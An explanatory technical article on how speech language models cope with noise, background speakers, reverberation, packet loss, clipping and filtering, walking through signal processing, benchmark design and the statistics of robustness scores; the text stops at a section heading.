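# Acoustic Robustness of Speech Language Models: Noise, Background Speakers, Reverberation, Packet Loss, Clipping and Filtering

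## How a spoken-dialogue system turns sound into an answer

A speech language model is a large language model that takes speech as input and replies in text, speech or both. Some voice assistants run on one; others put a speech recogniser in front of an ordinary text model. Either way, the sound that arrives has usually suffered some damage since it left the speaker's mouth, and the easiest way to see where is to follow a single request. A customer says to a courier company's assistant, "send a package to fifteen Oak Street", and a second or so later the assistant confirms the booking. (The request calls for an action, so one misheard word can send the parcel to the wrong house.)

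### From air to numbers

Speech is a wave of rapid changes in air pressure. The wave travels through the air, bounces off walls and furniture, and pushes on the membrane of a microphone, which converts it into a varying voltage. The wave's *amplitude* is the size of its swing above or below normal pressure. Its *frequency* is the number of times its pattern repeats per second, measured in hertz (Hz). In their textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) measure an "ee" vowel from a recorded phone call and find that the wave repeats 10 times in 38.75 milliseconds, a frequency of 258 Hz. This is the rate at which the speaker's vocal folds were opening and closing, and listeners perceive it as pitch.

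A computer cannot store a continuous wave, so a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. The *sampling rate* is the number of measurements per second, commonly 16,000 for microphone speech. Each measurement becomes a whole number, typically between −32,768 and 32,767 (16 bits). If the customer's request lasts 2.4 seconds, it becomes 38,400 numbers at that rate.

The sampling rate also limits the frequencies a recording can capture. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for the high half and one for the low half, so 16,000 samples a second cannot capture frequencies above 8,000 Hz. Jurafsky and Martin note that the telephone switching network passes only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, so 8,000 samples a second are enough for telephone speech.

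Sound powers vary so widely that engineers compare them on a logarithmic scale, in *decibels* (dB). The power of a stretch of sound is the average of its squared samples, and the difference in decibels between two sounds with powers $P_1$ and $P_2$ is $10\log_{10}(P_1/P_2)$. A difference of 0 dB means the powers are equal, 10 dB means the first is ten times the second, and 20 dB means it is a hundred times the second. A decibel figure always compares two powers, even when only one is stated. For the loudness of everyday sounds, the other is the power of the faintest sound a person can hear.

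### Where vowels and consonants lie

Any complex wave is a sum of simple waves of different frequencies, and a *spectrum* shows how strong each one is. Speech sounds have recognisable spectra. Vowels are loud and long, and their energy is concentrated in a few peaks at fairly low frequencies. For the vowel in "had", Jurafsky and Martin find peaks near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 Hz. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a 1920s toy that used one such peak. Radio Rex was a celluloid dog that moved when sound energy at 500 Hz, roughly the lowest peak of the vowel in "Rex", released a spring.

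To make consonants such as *s* and *f*, the speaker forces air through a narrow gap, where it becomes turbulent and produces a hiss with no regular repetition. Most of the energy of an *s* lies above about 4,000 Hz. An *f* is weaker, and its energy spreads over a wide band that also includes high frequencies. The courier request has an *s* in both "send" and "Street" and two *f*s in "fifteen". A telephone line removes much of this hiss, which is one reason people spell out names over the phone.

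### The log-mel spectrogram

Most speech encoders (the neural networks that turn sound into something a language model can use) start from a *log-mel spectrogram*, which shows sound energy over time and frequency, rather than from the raw samples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives typical settings for a current model. The software cuts the 16,000 Hz recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and computes a spectrum for each. It then sums the energy in each spectrum into 128 frequency bands, or channels, and takes the logarithm of each band's energy, since perceived loudness is also roughly logarithmic. The 2.4-second request becomes about 240 columns of 128 values.

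"Mel" refers to the spacing of the bands. The mel scale follows human pitch perception, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and a common formula for it is

$$m = 1127\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. The course slides *HG4052 · Speech Synthesis & Recognition* describe the bands as triangular filters that sit evenly on this scale, and so crowd together below 1,000 Hz. The effect is large. With 128 bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the formula puts about 45 of them in the lowest 1,000 Hz and only about six in the highest 1,000. Vowels get fine detail, and the hiss of an *s* gets a coarse outline.

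Each cell in this picture holds the total energy from all the sounds present, which matters a good deal for robustness. If a lorry passes while the customer says "fifteen", its energy goes into the same cells as the voice, and the picture doesn't show how much came from each. The speech encoder has to infer this from patterns it learned in training.

The encoder usually begins with convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the spectrogram. In Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, each filter in the first layer covers three columns, or about 40 milliseconds of sound. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is long enough to catch events such as the brief silence before a *p* or *t*. Transformer layers then relate distant parts of the recording to each other. Encoders also shorten the sequence. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder shortens it sixteenfold, producing one vector (a list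 of numbers) for every 160 milliseconds, so the language model receives the whole courier request as about 15 vectors.

### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

A *cascaded system* first transcribes the speech and then passes the text to a language model. In *MTVA-Bench*, a benchmark for the language models inside phone agents, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write that a production voice agent "is usually a cascade". In the agents they describe, a detector first judges where the caller's turn ends, though a pause in mid-sentence can mislead it and split a single request into pieces. A recogniser writes the transcript. The language model reads the transcript and chooses what to say and which tools to call, such as a booking system. A text-to-speech program then reads the reply aloud exactly as written. A courier company's phone agent is a current example, and AudioGPT is an older research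 system with the same layout.

In a cascade, the language model receives only a transcript of the sound. *WavChat*, a survey of spoken dialogue models (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), lists delay and the inability to process non-textual information among the weaknesses of cascades. The transcript leaves out emotion and tone of voice, and it usually doesn't show where the recogniser's output was uncertain. If the recogniser writes "fifty" where the customer said "fifteen", the language model receives "fifty" with no sign that it might be wrong.

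In an *end-to-end system*, the language model receives a representation of the sound itself instead of a transcript. Qwen3.5-Omni is a current example. Its two main parts are the Thinker, which takes in the encoder's vectors and produces the text of the reply, and the Talker, which generates the speech. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a theoretical delay of 435 milliseconds between audio input and the start of speech for the larger version.

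Definitions of "end-to-end" vary. Ji and colleagues call a system end-to-end only if its language model can also generate speech representations, so they classify Qwen2-Audio, which takes in sound but writes only text, as a cascade. That distinction matters little for damaged input, because the damage happens before the system replies, and Qwen2-Audio is end-to-end on the input side.

The two designs can also share components. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, an end-to-end model, uses an encoder initialised from Whisper, and a cascade may well use Whisper as its recogniser. An end-to-end model therefore does not necessarily process noisy sound with a different first stage from a cascade's. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), the cascades did better than the end-to-end models in background noise.

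### Continuous vectors and discrete tokens

End-to-end systems differ in what the encoder passes to the language model. In Qwen3.5-Omni, it passes *continuous vectors*, lists of numbers that can take any value. Other systems use *discrete tokens*, which come from a fixed list, like the text tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

*Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) describes a common way to turn speech into tokens. A pretrained encoder converts the speech into vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups the vectors and replaces each vector with its group's number. The software deletes consecutive repeats of the same number, sometimes merges frequent sequences, and adds the resulting units to the language model's vocabulary.

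*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a current model with a more elaborate scheme. The model takes features from a Whisper encoder, shortens the sequence fourfold, and then quantizes it in eight layers. The first layer picks the closest entry from its list (a *codebook*), and each later layer picks an entry to approximate the error that remains. This happens 12.5 times a second, so the courier request becomes 30 steps of eight tokens, or 240 in all. Moshi, an earlier model that can listen and talk at once, uses the same rate. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), Moshi represents the user's audio with tokens from eight codebooks every 80 milliseconds.

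Some models use both continuous vectors and discrete tokens. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a system that takes in 25 continuous vectors a second and generates speech as discrete tokens from a codebook of 6,561.

Rounding to a fixed list loses information, and sources disagree about how much that matters. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) warns that discretization reduces temporal and fine acoustic detail. The LongCat Team maintains that audio tokens can still carry emotion, tone and the speaker's surroundings. A little noise shifts a continuous vector slightly. Because a token represents the closest entry in the list, the same noise either leaves it unchanged or swaps it for another. Only testing can show which effect harms the answer less.

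### Word error rate

The usual score for a transcript is the *word error rate* (WER). *Module 1*, an online introduction to speech recognition, gives the formula as

$$\text{WER} = \frac{N_{\text{sub}} + N_{\text{ins}} + N_{\text{del}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

The numerator counts the substituted, inserted and deleted words, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of words the speaker said. "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street" has seven words. If the recogniser writes "send package to fifty Oak Street now", it has deleted "a", substituted "fifty" for "fifteen" and inserted "now", which makes three errors over seven words, or 43%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough words. For Chinese, which does not put spaces between words, testers count characters instead and report the character error rate (CER).

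WER counts all word errors equally. A transcript scores 14% whether its only error is the missing "a" or "fifty", though only the second error would misdirect the parcel. An end-to-end system also answers without producing a transcript. To measure its WER, testers have to ask it to transcribe, which is a different task from answering.

Jurafsky and Martin collect error rates that good recognisers reached around 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Acoustics explain only part of that spread, because dinner guests also speak more casually than audiobook readers, and casual conversation is harder to transcribe even in a quiet room.

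### Two families of distortion

*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of spoken interaction in Chinese, divides the damage into two broad types. The first comes from the acoustic scene and affects the sound while it is still in the air. It includes environmental noise, other people talking, and reverberation, the overlapping echoes of a room. The second comes from the device or the transmission and affects the signal as the microphone picks it up or afterward.

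Packet loss, clipping and filtering make up this second family. An internet call splits speech into small packets. When the network is congested, some packets arrive too late to use, so the receiving software discards them and part of a word is lost. Clipping happens when a peak exceeds the largest value the device can record. With 16-bit samples, any value above 32,767 is recorded as 32,767, which flattens the top of the wave. Low-pass filtering weakens high frequencies and can happen unintentionally. Li and colleagues mention clogged microphone ports, ageing hardware and badly aimed beamforming, a technique that combines several microphones to favour sound from one direction.

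The chain below shows where each kind of damage enters.

```
customer's mouth
   |
air and room            <-- noise, background speakers,
   |                        reverberation, distance
   |
microphone              <-- low-pass filtering (clogged port,
   |                        ageing hardware), clipping
   |
conversion to samples   <-- clipping
   |
pre-processing          <-- low-pass filtering (badly aimed
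   |                        beamforming)
   |
network, if any         <-- packet loss; telephone limit
   |                        of 4,000 Hz
   |
log-mel spectrogram
   |
speech encoder
   |
   +-- cascaded:    transcript --> language model --> answer
   |
   +-- end-to-end:  vectors or tokens --> language model --> answer
```

Distance from the microphone is physically part of the acoustic scene, because when a customer steps back from the phone, it picks up a weaker voice and relatively more echo. Li and colleagues simulate distance with a model of a room, although they list it at one point among the signal-processing artifacts.

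The order of the stages also matters, because each stage processes the output of the one before it. The lorry's noise and the customer's voice add together in the air, so their sum may exceed the microphone's range even when the voice alone would not. Clipping then flattens the peaks of the combined signal.

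## What acoustic robustness means and how it is measured

*Acoustic robustness* is the stability of a system's answer when the sound is damaged but the request is still recoverable from it. Suppose the courier's customer makes the same request in a quiet kitchen and again beside a busy road, and a careful listener can write down both recordings correctly. A robust assistant books the same delivery both times. TELEVAL, by Li and colleagues, uses nearly the same idea in its robustness test, which measures the "stability of semantic understanding" under realistic distortion.

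The definition compares how the same system handles clean and damaged audio, so a test needs both versions of every request. Testers also need to know whether the damaged version still contains the request. Existing tests meet the first requirement well, but most don't include a check for the second.

### Accuracy, accents and attacks

A model can be more accurate than another in noise and still be less robust, because robustness depends on how much accuracy drops as conditions worsen. On TELEVAL, Xiaomi's Mimo-Audio-Instruct answers 79.33% of clean questions correctly and averages 56.97% in the harshest conditions, while Baichuan-Omni-1.5 falls from 58.00% to 42.97%. Mimo-Audio-Instruct is the better choice for a noisy street because it is more accurate in both conditions. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 is more robust, since its accuracy drops by 15 points rather than 22.

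Tolerance of accents and hesitations is also separate from acoustic robustness. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, distinguishes three kinds of variation: the speaker (age, accent, pitch), the environment (noise, reverberation, clipping) and the content (mispronunciations, grammatical errors, and disfluencies such as "um" and false starts). An accent does not degrade the audio signal, but a model can still fail to understand it. Kimi-Audio, an open model from Moonshot, scores 53.51% on TELEVAL's quiz about Chinese culture when the questions are in Mandarin and 4.24% when they are in Shanghainese, with no noise in either version. The remedy in this case is more training on Shanghainese rather than a better microphone.

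Some cases are borderline. Li and colleagues also placed a cough, a laugh, a sneeze or the sound of throat-clearing before or after clean spoken questions. Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell from 65.33% to 56.33%. In one example, it identified a sneeze but never answered the question. Nothing masked or distorted the request, but this is still a robustness failure by the definition above because the request was perfectly audible. TELEVAL reports it under a different heading.

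Resistance to attack also needs its own tests, because an attack is designed around a particular model, unlike the noise of a passing lorry. The attacker searches for a small change to a recording that makes the model produce a chosen output, and the altered recording may sound normal to a person. A system can cope with many random noises and still fail on a much quieter one designed to attack it. Tests with random noise estimate average behaviour, so a good score on them does not show that a system can resist attacks.

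### When the request is gone

Some damage destroys part of the request. If a lost packet removes the end of "fifteen" in a delivery address, the recording may fit "fifty" equally well, and even a perfect model could not recover the house number from it. The assistant should then ask, "Was that fifteen or fifty?" If it guesses, it will often send the parcel to the wrong house, which is much worse than a delay of a few seconds.

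The usual scoring methods give low marks to an assistant that asks the user to repeat a request. TELEVAL counts a reply as correct if it contains one of the acceptable answers, so "Could you repeat that?" scores zero, the same as a confident wrong answer. *VocalBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the judge instead. The judge receives the written request and the reply but no audio, so it can't take into account how much of the request was intelligible. Its instructions reserve the lowest mark for replies that contain no usable advice, and a request to repeat contains none. Tuning an assistant to either score will therefore train it to guess when it can't make out what the user said.

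To separate the two situations, testers could ask people to transcribe the damaged recordings and see which are still intelligible. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a listening test on their distorted audio. At the most severe distortion levels, a fall in score therefore combines requests that the model failed to recover with requests that nobody could have recovered. This matters less when comparing two models on the same recordings, because the unintelligible requests lower both scores equally, but it matters a lot when someone takes a 40-point fall as a measure of how much a model could improve.

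### How the main tests are built

VoiceBench contains 6,783 spoken requests, but its robustness tests use only 199 of them. Chen and colleagues took these from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests for testing text models, after removing mathematics and coding tasks that are hard to say aloud. GPT-4o rewrote each request in a form that a speech synthesiser could pronounce, and Google's synthesiser read it. The average request has 16 words and lasts just under six seconds. The researchers distorted the recordings, collected each assistant's text reply, and had GPT-4o-mini mark it from 1 to 5 against the written request. They ignored spoken replies, partly because some assistants don't produce them. They also built two cascades for comparison, in which Whisper transcribes the speech and either LLaMA-3.1-8B or GPT-4o answers.

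Liu and colleagues followed this approach with new recordings, because the distorted VoiceBench recordings were not public at the time. They randomly picked 100 requests from a set of 200 that ask for suggestions or step-by-step guidance, such as how to bake a perfect loaf of bread. Each request appears in 36 distorted versions: six levels each of white noise and background noise, six reverberation times, eight low-pass cutoffs, five packet loss rates and five strengths of clipping. These versions account for 3,600 of VocalBench's 9,400 recordings.

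They publish exact scores for six of the 36 settings and describe these six as moderate, which understates how severe some of them are. One is white noise at −5 dB, where the noise has more than three times the power of the speech, and another is the loss of 70% of packets. Similar names can also refer to quite different kinds of damage. VocalBench's "far-field" condition is a low-pass filter, whereas TELEVAL tests distance with a simulated room.

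*VocalBench-zh* (2025) repeats the design in Mandarin with the same kinds of distortion. It covers 14 end-to-end models and a cascade of Whisper, the language model Qwen3-8B and the synthesiser CosyVoice2.

TELEVAL has the most detailed ladder of settings. It starts from 300 factual questions in a Chinese translation of a set called LlamaQA, questions like "Which is the longest river in South America?", read by synthetic voices. Li and colleagues then apply 11 kinds of distortion:

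- six kinds of added sound (white noise, babble, everyday noise, everyday noise with reverberation, one background speaker, several background speakers), each at six signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 20 dB;
- reverberation at five RT60 values and distance at five values from 1 to 5 metres;
- packet loss at five rates, clipping at six strengths and low-pass filtering at eight cutoffs.

This gives 65 settings with 300 recordings each, or 19,500 recordings in total. Each model always picks its most probable next token, so a rerun should give the same answers. A program, not a judge model, checks each answer against a list of acceptable strings.

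The kind of request affects the result as much as the kind of noise. A question about a river is redundant enough that a model can answer it after catching only "longest", "river" and "South America". A model that partly misunderstands a request for advice can still earn a middling mark. The courier's "fifteen", however, can't be recovered from the surrounding words. All four tests are therefore fairly lenient compared with a task in which the system has to act on an exact number or name.

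Quality checks on the recordings can also bias a comparison. For VocalBench-zh, Whisper transcribed every synthetic request, native speakers inspected the mismatches, and the testers regenerated problem recordings until the transcript matched the text. Because the cascade also uses Whisper, its transcripts of the clean recordings are nearly perfect. Its score on clean speech may therefore be slightly higher than it would be on recordings that weren't screened with Whisper, and its drop in noise correspondingly larger.

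### Scoring the loss

The simplest score is accuracy under distortion. The next is the drop in points, the clean score minus the damaged one. The *preservation rate* is a ratio:

$$\text{preservation rate} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{damaged}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

VocalBench and VocalBench-zh report this rate, averaged over conditions. TELEVAL's headline figure averages the accuracies at the harshest setting of each of the 11 distortions, such as −5 dB for babble or 50% for packet loss. The table below gives the different scores for five models from TELEVAL, with the last two columns calculated from the first two.

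| Model | Clean (%) | Worst-case average (%) | Drop (points) | Preservation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 79.33 | 56.97 | 22.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.00 | 50.24 | 20.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 68.33 | 38.79 | 29.5 | 56.8 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 58.00 | 42.97 | 15.0 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 45.67 | 28.24 | 17.4 | 61.8 |

Li and colleagues report the worst-case average under the name "Acoustic Robustness", and Mimo-Audio-Instruct ranks first on it. In an appendix, they compare clean with noisy accuracy and name Baichuan-Omni-1.5 as the most robust. Both statements are correct, but only the appendix comparison measures robustness as this section defines it. The worst-case average measures accuracy under noise, which is higher for models with more general knowledge.

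The drop in points has the opposite weakness, because a model with a low clean score has fewer points to lose. LLaMA-Omni2 loses fewer points than Mimo-Audio-Instruct, 17.4 against 22.4, but a larger share of its correct answers, 38% against 28%. The preservation rate corrects for this. It is probably the best of the four measures for questions with free-form answers and a true zero, provided the clean score is reported with it.

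A worst-case average also depends on the harshest level tested. Mimo-Audio-Instruct averages 41.3% across the six conditions with added sound at −5 dB, and 75.8%, close to its clean score, across the other five distortions at their harshest. Its worst-case average over all eleven is 56.97%, which is far from both. If the noise tests had stopped at 0 dB, it would have been 69.0%. The worst-case average is therefore useful for comparing models within TELEVAL, but not very useful for comparison with worst-case figures from other benchmarks.

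Preservation rates have a further trap, which shows up when the clean scores differ widely. In VocalBench-zh the cascade keeps 80.8% of its clean score and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 keeps 99.4%. The paper concludes that robustness is an inherent advantage of end-to-end systems. But the cascade scored 4.81 out of 5 on ordinary single requests and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 3.61. If those are close to the clean baselines of the robustness test, the cascade still averages about 3.9 on damaged speech and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 about 3.6. The system that lost more also gave the better answers afterwards. (Chen and colleagues found cascades the more resilient design, so the choice of score is only one part of a wider disagreement.)

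Scores near the top of a scale can also hide a decline in quality. Qwen3-Omni averages 4.985 out of 5 on single requests in VocalBench-zh. Its replies could become somewhat worse in noise and still earn a 5, leaving the preservation rate unchanged.

### A scale that starts at 1

Preservation rates can be more misleading for models that score near the bottom of the scale, because their scores have little room to fall. Mini-Omni, which has half a billion parameters, scores 1.36 in VocalBench's white noise at −5 dB. Its published preservation rate is 82.42%, which implies a clean score of only 1.65. From the rate alone, a reader could easily conclude that heavy noise barely affects the model.

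The judge's lowest mark, however, is 1, for a reply that "fails to provide any meaningful or usable advice". An assistant that answered every noisy request with nonsense would still score 1, and 1 divided by 1.65 is 61%. For Mini-Omni, then, a preservation rate of 61% would mean total failure. A fairer ratio subtracts the lowest possible score $m$ from both numbers:

$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{damaged}} - m}{S_{\text{clean}} - m} = 100 \times \frac{1.36 - 1}{1.65 - 1} \approx 55$$

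By this measure, Mini-Omni keeps about 55% of its original score above the floor. The correction can change how models rank. In the same noise, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 falls from 3.83 to 2.83, a preservation rate of 74%, which is lower than Mini-Omni's 82%. Measured from the floor, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 keeps 65%, more than Mini-Omni does.

That reversal isn't strong evidence either. Mini-Omni's corrected figure is a ratio of two small numbers, and a noisy score 0.05 higher would raise it from 55% to 63%. Its clean score of 1.65, between the judge's descriptions of "poor" and "weak", left very little room for a drop, so it is safer to conclude that the test can hardly measure the model's robustness.

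Any score from a judge who marks from 1 to 5 has the same floor. When Chen and colleagues combine VoiceBench's tasks into an overall score, they multiply these marks by 20, so a useless reply earns 20 points out of 100. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, since guessing among four options gets about 25%. TELEVAL's factual questions are better in this respect because a model that hears nothing will almost never guess the right answer.

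### How much of a difference is chance

Several models in TELEVAL score higher with distortion than without it. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gets 58.00% on clean speech and 63.67% with slight reverberation (an RT60 of 100 milliseconds). In VocalBench, VocalNet-8B's score under clipping is 102% of its clean score. Clipping seems unlikely to make speech easier to understand, so the first thing to check is how much these scores vary by chance.

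If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question of this kind correctly, its score on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{300}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. A different set of 300 similar questions would therefore quite often give 55% or 61%, and occasionally 53% or 63%. If the clean and reverberant scores came from two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 4 points. The gain of 5.67 points would then be 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable.

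Making many comparisons also produces some large differences by chance. TELEVAL's full table compares 11 models with their clean baselines in 65 settings each, for a total of 715 comparisons. Even if no distortion affected any model, about 16 of the 715 scores should be more than two standard errors above the baseline.

But the questions are the same in both conditions, and this allows a much sharper test. What matters is how many answers change. Suppose a model's score falls by 3 points, which is nine questions out of 300. Let $c$ be the number of questions it got right on clean speech and wrong on damaged speech, and $b$ the number that went the other way. The standard error of the difference is

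$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose accuracy falls by 3 points on a 300-question test because 12 answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The standard error of the fall is then 1.3 points, less than half the fall itself. If the distortion had no systematic effect, each of the 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time. If 60 answers had gone one way and 51 the other, the fall would still be 3 points, but it would be consistent with chance.

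Pairing helps because most of the variation between sets of questions has nothing to do with sound. Some questions are easy for a given model, and others are so hard that it answers them wrongly in every condition. Comparing each question with itself across conditions removes that variation.

TELEVAL's results table gives only totals for each setting, so it doesn't show how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 had a net gain of 17 correct answers in slight reverberation. That gain would be within two standard errors of zero only if more than 70 of the 300 answers had changed, which is a lot for such mild distortion, so it may not be pure luck. Someone with the individual answers could check this in a few minutes.

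Li and colleagues suggest instead that distortion in end-to-end models mostly causes small variations in the speech representation, without much harm to understanding. This would explain why a score stays level, but it would explain a rise only by chance, as small variations change some borderline answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Li and colleagues estimated sampling uncertainty for three of TELEVAL's conversational tasks by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the items, but they did not do so for the robustness test.

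VocalBench has only 100 requests per condition. If marks for individual replies have a standard deviation of about 1 on the five-point scale, as they plausibly do, the standard error of an average is 0.1. VocalNet-8B's rise under clipping, from 3.54 to 3.62, is smaller than that. Pairing would help here too, although the judge's marks vary somewhat even between nearly identical replies. As a rule of thumb, a difference of two or three points in a single setting of any of these tests deserves little attention, while a steady fall across five or six levels of the same distortion deserves more because chance rarely produces one.

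### Synthetic speech and real recordings

All four robustness tests add artificial distortion to synthetic speech. They use synthetic speech mainly because a test needs thousands of recordings, and Chen and colleagues describe collecting that many from people as prohibitively expensive. Synthesis also lets the same voice read the same words in every condition, so that only the distortion changes.

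Synthetic speech may not be a fair stand-in for human speech, even before noise is added. Chen and colleagues found that assistants rank in a consistent order whichever synthesiser produces the speech, but this finding does not cover human speech. VoiceBench includes some human speech in CommonEval, a set of 200 short requests that volunteers recorded on their own devices for Common Voice, a public collection. These requests differ from the synthetic ones, so a lower score on them could come from the wording as easily as from the voice.

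Scores can also change a lot without changing the ranking. Suppose every assistant in a comparison scored one point lower on human recordings than on synthetic speech. An assistant that fell from 3.5 to 2.5 on a scale that starts at 1 would keep its rank but lose 40% of its margin above the minimum. Someone who had only the synthetic result would badly overestimate how well it serves actual users. Human recordings differ from synthetic ones in several ways, including accents, hesitations, rooms and cheap microphones, so the gap wouldn't measure acoustic damage alone.

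In TELEVAL, Li and colleagues tested five models on casual remarks from recorded conversations and on synthesised versions of the same words. Each model's two scores differed by only 0.77 to 2.11 points out of 100. Three models did better on the human recordings and two on the synthetic ones, so neither type of speech had a consistent advantage. The top three kept their order, and the last two, which were 0.02 points apart on human speech, swapped places.

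This result is reassuring about the five models, but it covers only one task, casual chat, with no added distortion, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of speech as equivalent in general. Assessing robustness would also require comparing synthetic speech in simulated noise with human speech in real noise. A model might handle both kinds of speech equally well in a quiet room but not in a loud one, because human speech in a loud place differs from quiet-room speech with noise added.

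People in noisy places speak louder and at a higher pitch, with longer vowels and relatively more energy at high frequencies. This is called the Lombard effect. Simulations leave it out because they add noise to calm speech at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. A raised voice is usually easier for people to understand at the same ratio, and speaking louder also improves the ratio, so simulations may overstate the difficulty of real noise. But shouted requests may be unlike most of the speech in a model's training data, in which case simulations would understate the difficulty.

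Phones also process the sound in several steps before any model receives it, and an error at one step carries over into the next. In a typical call, noise suppression first removes whatever it classifies as background, such as traffic, and may also remove some of the hiss of an *s* or *f*. Automatic gain control then adjusts the volume, which can make the remaining noise louder during pauses. Next, a codec compresses the signal, which works better on clear speech than on speech mixed with leftover noise. If the network then loses packets, the receiving software fills the gaps with an estimate of the missing sound.

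The benchmarks mostly apply one distortion at a time, and their data suggest that this can underestimate the effect of combined distortions. TELEVAL has one combined condition, everyday noise with reverberation. For Mimo-Audio-Instruct, everyday noise at −5 dB lowers the score by 20 points, and the longest reverberation time alone lowers it by less than 4. Noise and reverberation together lower it by nearly 42 points, compared with about 24 if the separate effects are added.

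Testers could close part of this gap in software by passing noisy speech through a real noise suppressor and a real codec in the right order. It is harder to imitate a raised voice, or the hesitations and repetitions of someone who isn't sure the assistant can hear. The "clean" recordings are also not always perfectly clean. VocalBench-zh deliberately imitated some unclear voices and some sample recordings with background noise for its chat requests. If the robustness test draws on these requests, as VocalBench's does, its baseline is already slightly degraded, and the preservation rate will look slightly better than it should.

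The alternative is to record people in the places where they use assistants. CommonEval does this on a small scale, and newer benchmarks such as WearVox, which uses recordings from smart glasses, do it more systematically. Their scores are a better guide to what a user will experience. They are less useful for measuring robustness in the strict sense, because a request spoken beside a busy road has no clean version to compare it with. The speaker can repeat it indoors, but the pace, loudness and wording will differ. A second microphone close to the mouth can record a nearly clean copy, though it also picks up some traffic. Replaying clean speech through a loudspeaker in a real room keeps the words identical and still uses a real microphone, but it again leaves out the way people raise their voices in noise.

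## Environmental noise

Traffic, fans and crowded cafés produce *additive* noise, meaning that the microphone records the sum of their sound waves and the speaker's. Such noise harms speech mainly by *masking* it. When the noise has much more energy than the voice in the same frequency band at the same moment, it hides that part of the voice.

In a log-mel spectrogram, the energies of unrelated sounds add up on average, so a cell with speech energy $E_s$ and noise energy $E_n$ has a level of $10\log_{10}(E_s + E_n)$ decibels. If the noise in that cell is 10 dB weaker than the speech, it raises the level by only 0.4 dB, and the encoder receives almost the clean value. If the two are equal, the level rises by 3 dB. If the noise is 10 dB stronger, the level is only 0.4 dB above that of the noise alone, nearly the same as if the customer had said nothing. Each cell therefore goes from nearly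 clean to almost fully masked as the noise rises by about 20 dB, and this happens at a much lower noise level for the faint *f* of "fifteen" than for the loud vowel that follows.

### Mixing speech and noise

Most testers make noisy speech on a computer. They take a clean recording $s$ and a noise recording $n$, multiply the noise by a gain $g$, and add the two sample by sample:

$$y = s + g\,n, \qquad g = \sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n \cdot 10^{\text{SNR}/10}}}$$

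$P_s$ and $P_n$ are the average powers of the speech and noise recordings, and SNR is the target signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Suppose the speech has a power of 4 million (in squared sample values) and the noise 1 million. For 0 dB, the gain is 2, which raises the noise power fourfold to 4 million, the same as the speech power. For −5 dB, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316 and the gain is 3.56, which raises the noise power to about 12.6 million, or 3.2 times the speech power. For 20 dB, the gain is 0.2, and the noise has 1% of the speech power.

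The formula averages power over the whole recording, including pauses. If the customer talks for only half of a five-second recording, the voice's power during speech is twice its average, so noise mixed at a nominal 0 dB is 3 dB weaker than the voice while the customer is talking. Measuring $P_s$ only during speech would produce a noisier recording with the same 0 dB label.

Noise can be intermittent too. A dog bark that lasts half a second in a five-second clip concentrates all the noise energy in a tenth of the time, so the bark is 10 dB stronger than the clip's SNR label implies, and the rest of the clip is clean. The house number is probably lost if the bark coincides with "fifteen", but a bark during a pause does no harm.

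### White noise, babble and recorded sounds

Noises with the same signal-to-noise ratio can also have very different spectra. *White noise* is a steady hiss with equal power at every frequency, so in a recording sampled at 16,000 Hz, half of its power lies above 4,000 Hz and only an eighth below 1,000 Hz. Speech has most of its power at low frequencies. Suppose 80% of a voice's power lies below 1,000 Hz and 1% above 4,000 Hz. In white noise at 0 dB overall, the ratio is 8 dB in the low band and −17 dB in the high band, so the noise masks the hiss of *s* and *f* but leaves the vowels audible.

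Babble is made of voices, so its spectrum resembles that of the speech it masks, and the signal-to-noise ratio is similar in every frequency band. The voices also fill each other's pauses, which leaves few gaps in the noise. Recorded environmental sounds vary much more. Engine noise is mostly low-frequency, birdsong occupies a narrow frequency range, and many everyday sounds stop and start.

Testers take these sounds from a few public collections. Li and colleagues took white noise and babble from NOISEX-92, and street noise, background music and birdsong from the Deep Noise Suppression (DNS) Challenge, a competition for software that removes noise. Liu and colleagues drew their background noise at random from MUSAN, a collection of music, speech and noise.

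### Scores from 20 dB to −5 dB

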